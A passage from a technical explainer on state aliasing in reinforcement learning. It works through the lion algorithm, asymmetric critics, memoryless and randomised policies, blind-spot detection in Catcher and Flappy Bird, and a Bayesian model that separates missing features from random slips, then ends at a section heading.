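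A tester who can see the hidden state has a more direct method. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) applies this method to models that predict how a program's screen will change after a click, using pairs of cases with the same screen and action but different underlying states and outcomes. One such pair is enough to demonstrate aliasing.

A positive result on these tests doesn't always mean the agent will act badly. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives an example in which four states reduce to two without any loss, even though the reduced process is no longer Markov. History still helps predict the agent's next observation in the reduced process, but the agent doesn't need that prediction to choose well.

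### The lion algorithm

Whitehead and Ballard's remedy relies on an agent that can look around. Their block-stacking program can shift its attention from one block to another without moving anything, and each shift gives it another agent state, or view, of the same real situation. After every physical move it makes four such shifts, which give it several views to choose from and an estimated value for each action in each view.

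Once the program has chosen an action, the view that gives this action the highest value gets the "lion's share" of the responsibility for the result. Whitehead and Ballard call this combination of view and action the lion. After the move, the program compares the lion's value with the reward plus the highest discounted value that any view gives the new situation. If the lion's value was too high, the view may be inconsistent, so the program resets the lion's value to zero. Otherwise it makes an ordinary one-step update. The other views receive smaller adjustments, in proportion to the lion's error.

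Suppose the corridor agent could also look at a number on the wall. At s2 it would then have two views, x and "2". Experience at s5 raises the value of x above 2,048, so x becomes the lion at s2. The move to s3 then proves to be worth no more than 2,048, so the program resets x to zero. The view "2", whose value is always correct, then becomes the lion.

The method needs a deterministic world. In such a world, the value of a consistent view eventually stops overshooting, provided that a consistent view also determines the action in every state on the way to the goal. In a random world, an action might give a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The first 0 after the estimate has risen then triggers a reset, even though the view leaves nothing out.

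It also needs at least one consistent view of every real state. Without the number on the wall, the program would keep resetting x and have nothing to replace it with.

The reset is drastic. Before it, Whitehead and Ballard tried the milder method of subtracting the variance of a view's returns from its value, but this worked poorly on their task. Once the agent begins to settle on a policy, it meets some of the real states behind a view far more often than others, so the returns from even a very inconsistent view can vary little. Jodogne and Piater collected their databases with random moves, which makes this less of a problem.

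### A feature that leaves no trace

All these methods depend on contradictions in the agent's experience, and a feature absent from the simulator produces none. In the simulator with no ambulances, the one-step errors have no spread, and earlier observations add nothing. Allen and colleagues prove that the λ-discrepancy is exactly zero for any MDP, and this simulator is an MDP because the agent's description is its full state. The lion algorithm would reset nothing. All these measures indicate that the agent's description is complete, which is true for the simulator.

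The contradictions appear only on real roads, where blocking the first ambulance brings a penalty. An agent could detect the aliasing then if it were still learning and received the penalty, but many deployed agents neither learn nor receive penalties.

### A critic that sees the whole simulator

Simulators offer another remedy for aliasing, because during training they can supply information that the agent will not have later. In actor-critic algorithms, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the action values from which the actor learns. An asymmetric version gives the critic the simulator's full state, while the actor receives only its own, less complete description. This is possible because only the actor is needed after training.

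In the corridor, a critic that distinguishes s2 from s5 assigns a value of 1,638 to going left from s3 and 2,560 to going right. The actor learns to go right everywhere, although it still can't distinguish the two positions.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain the advantage with upper bounds on the critic's error. They study critics that are linear in a fixed set of features. For an ordinary critic the bound has four terms. One shrinks as the number of updates grows, one reflects the limits of a linear critic, and one comes from a mismatch between the states where an update starts and those where it ends. The fourth comes from aliasing:

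ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) × ‖ E[ Σ γ^(kn) ‖b̂ − b‖ ] ‖, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here n is the number of steps in each update, and b and b̂ are probability distributions over the real states at step kn. b uses everything the agent has observed and done, while b̂ uses only its current agent state. The inner bars measure the distance between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outer bars average over the situations the agent visits. In the corridor, the agent's history always determines its position, but given x alone, s2 and s5 are equally likely, so the distance at x is ½. The fourth term disappears for the asymmetric critic.

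In their example, an agent chooses between two labelled doors, one to a room with treasure and one to a room with a tiger. Both rooms are dark and look the same. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent can never leave it. With γ = 0.8, standing at the treasure door has a value of 4 for an agent that always enters, and standing at the tiger's door has a value of 0. A one-step critic that receives only the agent's observations gives both doors a value of 2, because both lead to "dark", so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either door even though the agent can read the labels.

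A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error in every task. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that another term, which measures how well the actor's update can fit the critic's estimates, may grow when the critic uses information the actor lacks.

The asymmetric critic cannot help with a feature missing from the simulator, because the "full state" in these theorems is the state of the training environment. In the simulator with no ambulances, that state does not include them, so the critic has no more information than the actor. The distributions b and b̂ are identical there and the aliasing term is already zero, yet the agent still blocks every ambulance it meets. The critic could help only after someone had added ambulances to the simulator.

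## Two states that need opposite actions

In the corridor, moving right was the best action in both positions that looked the same. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies a smaller problem in which the merged states need opposite actions. It has two real states, 1a and 1b, which the agent represents as a single state.

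| Real state | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | −R, stays in 1a | R, moves to 1b |
| 1b | R, moves to 1a | −R, stays in 1b |

The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent in the same state. An agent that could see the real state would choose the right action at every step.

### A fixed action leads to the state where it is wrong

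With only one agent state, a deterministic memoryless policy must always choose A or always choose B. Suppose the agent always chooses A and starts in 1b. It earns R on the first step and moves to 1a, where A is wrong. Since a wrong action doesn't move the agent, it stays in 1a and loses R at every later step. If it starts in 1a, it loses R from the first step. An agent that always chooses B gets stuck in 1b in the same way.

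With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return with full observation is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The best return for a fixed action is

1 − 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 − 9 = −8.

Two other policies do better without seeing the real state.

| Policy | Return | Wrong steps in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Right action in each real state | 10 | none |
| Strict alternation of A and B | 8 or 10 | none |
| Fair coin | 0 on average | half |
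| One fixed action | −10 or −8 | all |

In the driving example, the share of ambulances depended only on the roads. Here the agent's policy determines how often each state occurs. An agent that always chooses A ends up spending all its time in 1a, the only one of the two real states where A is wrong.

### What a coin changes

An agent that tosses a fair coin is right half the time in either state, so it averages 0 per step. It never gets stuck, because the coin eventually picks the right action. An agent that always takes action A is always wrong in state 1a and never wrong in state 1b, so its errors are systematic. The coin makes the error probability ½ in both states, so even an observer who sees the real state can't predict the next mistake.

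Suppose more generally that the agent chooses A with probability p. After A it is always in 1a, because A either moves it there or leaves it there, and after B it is always in 1b. In the long run it therefore spends a share p of its time in 1a, where A is wrong, and the rest in 1b, where B is wrong. Its error rate is p² + (1 − p)², and its average reward per step is

−R(2p − 1)².

The average reward is highest at p = ½. Mixing helps here because the policy affects how often the agent is in each state as well as which action it takes, so the average reward is a curve in p. In the ambulance example with a known share of ambulances, the expected loss was a straight line in the mixing probability, so mixing could not help.

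Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a learning algorithm on this problem. The algorithm repeatedly estimates which actions do better than the current average and shifts a little probability towards them. Starting from a policy that chose A 10 per cent of the time, it ended close to choosing A half the time.

They also tested it on a more practical problem with the same structure. A dispatcher assigns arriving jobs to three servers, each fastest at one type of job. It can see a job's type but not the queues. The best fixed rule sends each job to the server fastest at its type and places 87 per cent of jobs, while the rest arrive at a full server and are lost. Half of all jobs are of the first type, so the fixed rule fills that type's server. The learned policy sent about a quarter of first-type jobs to the server for the rarest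 type and placed 95 per cent of all jobs.

Merging states also complicates the choice of what to maximise. In an MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. Singh and colleagues prove that there may be no such policy when states are merged, and their two-state problem is an example. At γ = 0.9, the best memoryless policy chooses B about 53 per cent of the time if the agent starts in 1a, and A about 53 per cent of the time if it starts in 1b. The gain over a fair coin is less than 0.03. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing policies by their average reward per step, which doesn't depend on the starting state if every policy eventually reaches all the states.

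### One remembered action

The agent is always in 1a after A and in 1b after B, so its last action determines the real state. An agent that remembers its last action and takes the other one is right at every step except possibly the first. Its return is 10 if the first guess is right and −1 + 9 = 8 if it is wrong.

An agent can also alternate by using a clock instead of remembering its actions, for example by taking A on odd steps and B on even ones. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan study such timetables in harder problems in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024). In one, an agent moves along numbered positions and can see only whether its position is odd or even. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves it forward, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. With γ = 0.9, an agent that sees its exact position can earn a discounted return of 10,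 while the best fixed rule for the limited view earns 4.022. Randomising makes almost no difference, but a timetable that repeats every three steps earns 7.479, and one that repeats every nine steps earns 9.607. A longer timetable is not always better, since the best four-step one earns only 6.184.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, give the agent a bit that it can set and clear as it acts. In one of their tasks, a cart travels between a loading point and an unloading point but can't see whether it is loaded. At every position in between, a full cart and an empty cart need to go in opposite directions. One bit, changed at each end of the track, is enough to solve the task. The designers knew how much memory to provide here, whereas an agent with a learned history has to learn what to keep.

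### The size of the loss

The difference between full observation and the best fixed action is

R / (1 − γ) − (R − γR / (1 − γ)) = 2γR / (1 − γ).

At R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is 18. Singh and colleagues conclude that confounding just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, since the loss grows without limit as R grows. Performance therefore need not decline gently when an agent misses only a little of the state.

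The discount factor γ shows the weakness of a fixed action better than R does. Increasing R only rescales every loss, including that of alternation, which makes at most one mistake and so loses at most 2R. With R fixed at 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the fixed action's loss from 18 to 198, while alternation still loses at most 2. As a share of the range between always right and always wrong, the fixed action's loss is exactly γ, so an agent that gives heavy weight to the distant future loses nearly the whole range.

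### What Q-learning converges to

Singh and colleagues also prove what happens when ordinary Q-learning treats agent states as if they were real states. The theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy, meaning the policy that chooses the actions while the agent gathers data. This policy must keep trying every action. Under the usual conditions on the learning rate, the estimates then converge to the solution of

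Q(x, a) = Σ P(s | x) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | s, a) max Q(x′, a′)].

The outer sum runs over the real states s that share agent state x, the inner sum over the next agent states x′, and the maximum over the next actions a′. P(s | x) is the probability, under the behaviour policy, that the real state is s when the agent state is x. Q-learning therefore weights each real state by how often it occurred in the data, which depends on the behaviour policy.

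The two-state problem shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses A on 10 per cent of steps, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9. The agent then spends 90 per cent of its time in 1b, where A is right. The average reward for A in the data is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and for B it is −0.8. Since there is only one agent state, the solution is

Q(A) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 and Q(B) = −0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.4.

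The learned policy always chooses A. Its estimated return is 8, but its true return is −8 at best. The data made A look good because the agent mostly chose B, which kept it in the state where A was right. Once the agent always chooses A, it stops visiting that state. More data from the same behaviour policy would only make the estimate of 8 more precise.

If the behaviour policy chooses A on 90 per cent of steps instead, Q-learning assigns B the higher value. In general, it assigns the higher value to whichever action the agent used less. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to its latest estimates could swing back and forth between the two, much as the corridor agent did. The theorem does not cover this case because the behaviour policy is no longer fixed.

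In an MDP, by contrast, Q-learning eventually learns the same values under any behaviour policy that tries every action in every state often enough. Singh and colleagues note that no algorithm can keep this advantage in a partially observable task. Sinha and colleagues measured the behaviour policy's effect in a task with six real states and two observations. They ran the same algorithm with three behaviour policies, which differed only in how often they chose each action after each observation. The learned policies were worth 0, 1.064 and 2.633. The last figure is the highest that any fixed, deterministic memoryless policy can reach in the task.

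When the algorithm was then allowed to learn separate policies for odd and even steps, the best result rose to 6.793, but a poor choice of behaviour policy reduced the result to 0.532. A policy that alternates between steps can therefore do much better than a fixed one and still depend just as much on the data.

Ordinary Q-learning can't learn to flip a coin, because its final policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025), by the same three researchers, analyses a version that adds a bonus for randomness. This version also converges, usually to a randomised policy. In the two-state problem, with the paper's setting for the bonus and data in which A makes up 10 per cent of actions, it would choose A about 83 per cent of the time. The average reward would be −0.44 per step, compared with −1 for always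 choosing A and 0 for the fair coin. The policy it reaches still depends on the behaviour policy, and the paper contains no guarantee that this is the best policy the agent's description allows.

### Memoryless policies in practice

Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so every known method becomes impractically slow on large problems in the worst case. Researchers believe the search is even harder when the policy can use its whole history. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a proof that this problem, finding an optimal policy for a POMDP, is PSPACE-complete.

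Worst cases are a poor guide to typical ones, however. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) tested Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that credits each reward to earlier actions as well as the latest one. This lets it use the outcome beyond a merged state, as the two-step estimates did in the corridor. In one maze, where the agent could see only the eight squares around it, there were about 10¹⁸ possible memoryless policies. Sarsa(λ) found one that needed 416 steps in total from the 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that knew its exact position. Littman's much slower search, which is guaranteed to find the best memoryless policy, had also found one that needed 416.

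In another of their mazes, a square next to a penalty looks the same as two harmless squares elsewhere. The best fixed action for all three is to go north, which avoids the penalty but keeps the agent bumping into a wall in the far corner until it happens to slip sideways. The results for this maze come from both papers.

| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Best fixed memoryless policy | 0.024 |
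| Randomised memoryless policy | 0.047 |
| Policy with one earlier observation | 0.1124 |
| Policy that tracks the probability of each position | 0.12 |

Randomising roughly doubles the reward, but remembering one observation brings it most of the way to the best result. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 fixed policies, so the low figure in the first row is due to the agent's description, not a failure of learning.

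A poor result in a partially observable task can also have causes unrelated to the missing information. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined popular simulated walking tasks that hide either positions or velocities from the agent. In several of these tasks, a recurrent network with the reduced description did better than a memoryless agent with the full state, so the type of network apparently mattered more than the hidden features. Tao and colleagues recommend first checking that an otherwise similar agent improves when it receives more of the state. A benchmark measures how well an algorithm copes with hidden information only if it passes this check.

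The learning algorithm can also reduce performance more than the lack of memory does. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates both losses for a control task with an unobserved state. The loss from learning is several times larger, and it grows as the hidden state changes faster, even though memory then matters less for the best policy. In the two-state problem, the best memoryless policy has a value 10 lower than the best policy with full observation, and an agent that settles on a fixed action through Q-learning loses at least 8 more.

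## Catcher and Flappy Bird with an unseen object type

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested agents with a missing feature in two video games, Catcher and Flappy Bird. They published their first results in 2018 and extended them in 2020. In each game, an agent learned in one version and then played a second version with a new type of object, which the agent's description of the game could not distinguish from the old type. The second version stood in for the real world but was also a simulation, which gave the researchers full control over what was hidden from the agent.

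### Catcher

In Catcher, fruit falls straight down at a constant speed, and the agent moves a paddle left or right or keeps it still. The agent state has three variables: the paddle's horizontal position x_p, the fruit's horizontal position x_f and the fruit's height y_f. With W for the width of the screen, the simulator's reward is

W − |x_p − x_f|.

The agent therefore learns to get under the fruit and stay there.

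In the second version, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruit on the right half is bad. For a bad fruit, the reward is |x_p − x_f|, which grows as the paddle moves away. There is also a penalty of 100 when the paddle is directly under the fruit. The agent's three variables do not include the type of fruit.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the screen is 10 units wide, the fruit falls one unit per step, and each reward depends on the positions after the move. A bad fruit is at position 8 and height 4, and the paddle is at position 5. The real state is (5, 8, 4, bad). The state map drops the last entry, so the agent state is (5, 8, 4), where the agent has learned to move right.

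| Agent state | Action | Reward if the fruit is good | Reward if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 8, 4) | right | 8 | 2 |
| (6, 8, 3) | right | 9 | 1 |
| (7, 8, 2) | right | 10 | −100 |
| (8, 8, 1) | stay | 10 | −100 |
| Total | | 37 | −197 |

A player who could see that the fruit was bad would move left at every step and earn 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 22.

The better the agent has learned the simulator's task, the more reliably it moves under bad fruit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested an undertrained agent. They found that, without help, it had a less severe worst case than the fully trained one, because its clumsy moves sometimes kept it away from bad fruit. They attributed this to the particular game and its rewards.

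Even without seeing the fruit's type, the agent could come close to the best possible result in episodes like this one by stopping one step short of every fruit on the right, earning 35 for a good fruit and 5 for a bad one. If one fruit in ten is bad, the averages are as follows.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Stand under every fruit | 13.6 |
| Stop one step short | 32 |
| See the type and act on it | 35.5 |

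Only 3.5 of the total loss of 21.9 comes from the missing feature, and the other 18.4 comes from training in a game where no fruit was bad. Stopping short is better than standing underneath when more than one fruit in 102 is bad, but the agent has no incentive to learn it in the simulator.

### Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between an upper and a lower pipe. At each step it either flaps upwards or does nothing and sinks. The game's five variables are the positions of the two pipes, the bird's height, its velocity and its distance from the pipes. In the simulator, passing a pair of pipes gives a reward of 10, crashing gives a reward of −10, and each step above a certain height gives 0.1. The agent learns to approach high and swoop down into the gap.

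The second version of Flappy Bird has steel pipes, which change nothing, and copper pipes. Copper pipes close to the ground can cause a heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low. Near copper pipes, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each step below a certain height and a penalty of 100 for flying high. The agent has no variable for the pipe material.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap lies between heights 2 and 5, and the bird is flying level at height 8, six units away. If the pipes are copper, the real state is (5, 2, 8, 0, 6, copper) and the agent state is (5, 2, 8, 0, 6). The agent has learned to flap and stay high in this state. Each step of doing so earns 0.1 points if the pipes are steel and loses 100 if they are copper. After three steps and a successful dive through the gap, the agent has 10.3 points with steel pipes and −290 with copper ones, leaving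 aside any small rewards during the dive.

In the experiment, the agent acting alone had an average reward of −318.77. When a helper program chose every action, the average was 12.69. The helper had learned the best policy with the pipe material among its inputs. Since a crash subtracts only 10 from the reward, the agent's result is roughly what three penalties for flying high would produce.

The size of this loss depends on the penalty, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues set at 100 to represent a serious danger. If they had set it at 1, the agent would have flown the same way, because its simulator had no copper pipes, but three penalties would have subtracted fewer points than one successful passage adds. The experiment is good evidence that the agent takes the wrong action at copper pipes, but it doesn't measure how much harm such errors would do outside the game. The difference of 331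 points also combines the loss from the missing feature with the loss from the simulator's wrong mix of states. Separating them would require a third agent, trained among copper pipes with the same five variables.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested a compromise between no help and constant help. The helper first monitored the agent and corrected its unacceptable actions. A second program learned from these corrections to predict which agent states were blind spots, and the agent asked for help only in those states. It asked 21 per cent of the time and averaged −147.21, which closes about half the gap. With a lenient helper, it asked 14 per cent of the time and averaged −125.44.

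Some loss remained, partly because the helper always stepped in before the agent reached the most dangerous states, so the program had no labels for them. In the 2020 version, the program estimated where the agent had been heading and marked those states as unacceptable too. This brought the reward closer to the best possible without letting the agent fly into danger.

### How a blind spot can have a visible location

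Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe. Without this correlation, the program couldn't predict blind spots in states that no one has labelled. The researchers built the correlation into Catcher by making bad fruit fall only on the right half of the screen. The agent can't see whether a fruit is bad, but it can see which half the fruit is on.

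The pattern is especially simple with a strict helper, who accepts only the best action. Good fruit calls for moving closer and bad fruit for moving away, so nearly every agent state with a fruit on the right is a blind spot. A program trained on labels for randomly chosen states had almost no trouble finding this rule. On states it had not seen, its F1 score was 0.994. (The F1 score combines the share of blind spots found with the share of flagged states that really are blind spots, and 1 is perfect.)

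With a lenient helper, a state far from the fruit may be acceptable even on the right, so the program also has to learn how distance and height matter. Its score on unseen states dropped to 0.700. Labels from corrections gave lower scores, 0.461 with the strict helper and 0.520 with the lenient one, because an agent playing the game visits some parts of it much more than others. The near-perfect score depends on a simple boundary and random sampling, and an engineer can't count on either outside a game.

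*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) had earlier made a similar assumption about classifiers. It describes a program trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats, which therefore labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The program's mistakes cluster among white dogs, so finding one helps a searcher find more. The paper adds that if the available features did not characterise the mistakes, no learning algorithm could do better than blind search.

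The dog classifier has data on noses and whiskers, and with better training examples it could learn to recognise the white dog. The Catcher agent's features, however, can only show where bad fruit is possible.

### Bad fruit everywhere

A small change to Catcher removes the correlation. Suppose 1,000 fruits fall, half on each side, and one in five on the right is bad, while none on the left are. A helper who watches only the right half checks 500 fruits and sees all 100 bad ones.

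If the bad fruit is instead spread evenly, one in ten is bad wherever it falls. There are still 100 bad fruits, and the agent still tries to get under every one. Someone who can see the type can predict these errors as before, so they are still systematic, but the three visible variables no longer help to find them. If the helper can check only 500 fruits, any choice based on position will include 50 bad ones on average, and the helper has to check all 1,000 to be sure of seeing all 100.

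A program could still learn a perfect map of the blind spots in this version. With a strict helper, the map would mark nearly the whole screen. It would be correct by the definition, which requires only one bad real state per agent state, but an agent that followed it would ask for help all the time.

The helper could still use distance to decide when to start checking a fruit. The large penalty applies only directly under the fruit, so the helper could wait until the paddle was about to get there. This would shorten each check but wouldn't reduce the number of fruits to check.

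The even spread also differs from a regular sequence. If every tenth fruit were bad, position would still give no clue, but an agent that counted the fruits could avoid every bad one. An agent can infer the hidden feature only if it is connected to something the agent can observe or remember.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose both the hidden features and the places where they mattered, so we can't learn from their games how often such connections exist in practice. The ambulance's size and colour are plausible clues, but a worn battery may look like a fresh one. In 2019, MIT CSAIL described work with autonomous cars and robots as the next step, and the 2020 paper still listed it as future work.

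### Why safe outcomes are weak evidence

As in the ambulance example, no number of acceptable actions can prove that an agent state is safe. But each one makes a blind spot less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the bad real state occurs there.

Suppose 30 per cent of all agent states are blind spots. Within each blind spot, a share b of the visits involves a bad fruit and produces an unacceptable label. After n safe visits in a row, the probability that the state is a blind spot is

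0.3(1 − b)ⁿ / [0.3(1 − b)ⁿ + 0.7].

| Safe visits in a row | Probability of a blind spot if b = 10% | If b = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 13% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 14% |
| 300 | practically 0 | 2% |

Ten safe visits to a state are considerable evidence against a blind spot there if one fruit in ten would be bad, but almost no evidence if only one in a hundred would be.

The program that combines the helper's labels makes a similar calculation using the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates from the labels how common blind spots are and how often they produce unacceptable labels. The algorithm estimates a single rate for all blind spots, so it can underestimate the probability that a state is a blind spot when the bad case is unusually rare there. If it estimates a rate of 10 per cent, it will put that probability at about 2 per cent after 30 safe visits. For a state with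 a true rate of 1 per cent, the probability should be 24 per cent.

Meeting a modest standard also takes a lot of data. In the Catcher episode, standing under the fruit was a better choice than stopping short only if fewer than one fruit in 102 was bad. To be 95 per cent confident of this, an observer needs to see 305 fruits in a row without a bad one, by the same calculation as for the ambulances. With 11 paddle positions, 11 fruit positions and 10 heights, the game has 1,210 agent states, so testing each one separately would take about 369,000 observations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used 50,000 labels in their high-budget runs. In practice, observers have to pool evidence from similar states, which again relies on the assumption that visible features show where the blind spots are.

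Pooling can mislead if the states are less alike than they look. For example, a thousand safe catches on the left half are no evidence about the right half. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, restrict their calculations to one stable set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day within a narrow range of speeds. They also find that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In Catcher, such a record would count missing a good fruit by one step and standing under a bad one as one failure each, although the penalty is 1 point per step for the first and more than 100 for the second.

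A safe label can also be correct for the current step and still lead an agent into danger later. In one Flappy Bird test, the lenient helper first demonstrated the task, then reviewed the choices along the way where the agent differed from the demonstration. It judged the early choices acceptable because the bird was still low. The agent therefore didn't ask for help there, climbed, and flew high past copper pipes. It asked only 5 per cent of the time and scored −373.46 on average, worse than the −316.17 of an agent that never asked.

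All these labels came from a simulated helper with access to every hidden feature. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues) acknowledges that people are less reliable, because they have blind spots too and make errors in execution. If a human helper also overlooks the bad fruit, the agent's mistake is recorded in the data as safe.

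## Separating a missing feature from random slips in demonstrations

In the video-game experiments, the researchers knew which feature the agent lacked because they had left it out. An engineer with a log of a robot's mistakes has to work out whether a missing feature caused them, and the remedy depends on the answer. A robot that can't detect wet floors needs a new sensor, while one that detects them but sometimes slips needs more practice or better motor control. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, try to distinguish missing features from random slips using behaviour alone.

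Their Generative Error Model (GEM) uses demonstrations by an actor, which can be a person, a robot or a trained agent. An observer sees the full real state at each step and knows the optimal policy, so the observer must already have the feature that the actor may lack.

### From actions back to causes

GEM describes how an action comes about in four steps.

1. A vector b has one entry for each feature of the real state, 1 if the actor can't observe the feature and 0 if it can. For an agent that observes its horizontal and vertical distance from an object but not the object's colour, b = (0, 0, 1).
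2. The actor's observation, o, is the real state without the features marked 1. The vector b thus determines the state map.
3. The observer knows the best action only for complete states, so GEM fills the gaps in o with values the actor may be assuming. The result is the implicit state, s. A colour-blind agent might treat every object as green.
4. The actor takes the best action for the implicit state with probability 1 − η and a random action with probability η. GEM considers noise rates, η, from 1 to 40 per cent.

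Inference runs these steps backwards. With D for the demonstrations and aᵢ for the action at step i,

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏ᵢ Σ P(s | oᵢ) π*(aᵢ | s, η), summed over the implicit states s.

A combination of b and η is probable if it was plausible beforehand and makes the observed actions likely. In small tasks, GEM computes this probability exactly. In larger ones, it estimates the probability by alternately drawing b given η and η given b, then counting how often each combination comes up. It can also estimate the implicit state, which shows what the actor was probably assuming.

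### Ten errors in a hundred trips

An invented log for the warehouse cart shows how much the pattern of errors matters. The cart makes 100 trips through clear aisles, 10 of them on wet floors. It should drive slowly on wet floors and fast on dry ones, but it picks the wrong speed 10 times. For simplicity, a slip always means picking the opposite of the intended speed.

| Explanation | Chance of error on a wet floor | Chance of error on a dry floor |
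|---|---|---|
| The cart lacks the floor feature and assumes "dry" | 1 − η | η |
| The cart observes the floor but slips | η | η |

Suppose all 10 errors are on wet floors. If a missing feature explains them and η is 1 per cent, the probability of this log is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If they are random slips, the probability is highest when η is 10 per cent, where it is 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The log is therefore about 48 trillion times as probable under the missing-feature explanation.

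Now suppose one error is on a wet floor and nine are on dry floors. A cart that lacked the floor feature would have had to slip 18 times, nine on dry floors and nine on wet floors, where it slowed down correctly only by chance. Even at the noise rate that fits best, 18 per cent, this explanation is 2.3 million times less likely than slips alone.

Fisher's exact test is simpler and checks only whether errors depend on the floor. If they don't, every set of 10 trips out of the 100 is equally likely to be the set with errors, and the test calculates the probability that at least as many of those 10 would be on wet floors as were observed.

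| Errors on 10 wet trips | Errors on 90 dry trips | Better explanation | Odds in its favour | Chance of so many wet errors if the floor is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | missing feature | 48 trillion to 1 | 1 in 17 trillion |
| 4 | 6 | slips | 66 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 9 | slips | 2.3 million to 1 | 67% |

In the middle row, the errors probably depend on the floor, even though the comparison favours random slips. A cart that lacked the feature should have failed on nearly every wet floor, but this one failed on only four. A floor sensor that works about half the time would explain the log better than either explanation being compared. The odds can strongly favour one explanation over another even when both are wrong.

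### A colour-blind agent

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested GEM on a 10 × 10 grid containing one object. The agent was supposed to collect the object if it was green and avoid it if it was red, but it could not observe colour and treated every object as green. It also took a random action 10 per cent of the time. Of the eight possible vectors, the correct one was (0, 0, 1). From 100 data points, GEM assigned it a probability of 70 per cent, averaged over 100 runs.

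GEM estimated the noise rate badly. The true rate was 10 per cent, but GEM rated 40 per cent most likely, the highest value allowed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a higher rate permits more randomness and so accounts for the data more easily. That can't be the whole explanation, because a higher rate also makes every correct action less likely. If an agent departs from the expected action on 10 of 100 steps, a slip rate of 10 per cent makes that record about 7 billion times as likely as a rate of 40 per cent does. The trained agent probably also departed from the observer's policy in ways that weren't slips, such as taking a different route of equal length, and GEM could only count these departures as noise.

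The noise term is still useful. When the agent acted randomly 30 per cent of the time, a version of GEM with the noise fixed at 1 per cent attributed the random actions to additional missing features, while the full version recovered the correct vector.

Assuming too low a slip rate can make random slips look like a missing feature. In a simplified example, an actor sees every relevant feature but departs from the better of two actions in 30 of 100 choices. If we assume that it lacks a feature and has to guess, each choice has a probability of ½, and the whole record has a probability of ½¹⁰⁰. If we assume that it sees everything and slips 1 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.01³⁰ × 0.99⁷⁰, which is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰, so the false explanation fits the record far better. With an assumed slip rate of 30 per cent, full sight becomes the better explanation by about 3,700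 to 1.

The implicit state has limits too. GEM estimated a probability of about 80 per cent that the agent's actions matched an assumption of "green", but it can't distinguish an agent that weighs both colours at every step from one that assumes green eight times out of ten. It also handles compromises poorly. In Catcher, GEM would have to treat the sensible policy of stopping one step short as noise, because that isn't the best action for either kind of fruit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a variant that learns the actor's policy directly from its observations, but it requires more computation.

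### Salt and sugar

In the second test, human participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. They saw the menu again for one minute after every five dishes. The recipes called for salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which.

The 2,420 recorded actions had an error rate of about 24 per cent. Mix-ups of salt and sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and the other 17 came from causes such as forgetting an ingredient. GEM was used to infer which of 14 ingredient locations a participant could not identify, with at most three unknown. There are 470 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. GEM found exactly the right two locations about 30 per cent of the time. It also inferred that people most often mistook the salt for sugar.

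This is far better than chance but too unreliable to justify redesigning a kitchen based on one participant's data. The measure is strict, since an answer with both correct locations and one false one counts as a failure. A version with the noise fixed at 1 per cent again did very poorly, while one fixed at 20 per cent did about as well as GEM. Because GEM estimates the noise, nobody has to know the rate beforehand.

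The noise term also doesn't fully capture forgetting. A participant who misremembers a recipe may leave out the same ingredient every time, which is a systematic error not caused by a missing feature.

### When the two explanations look alike

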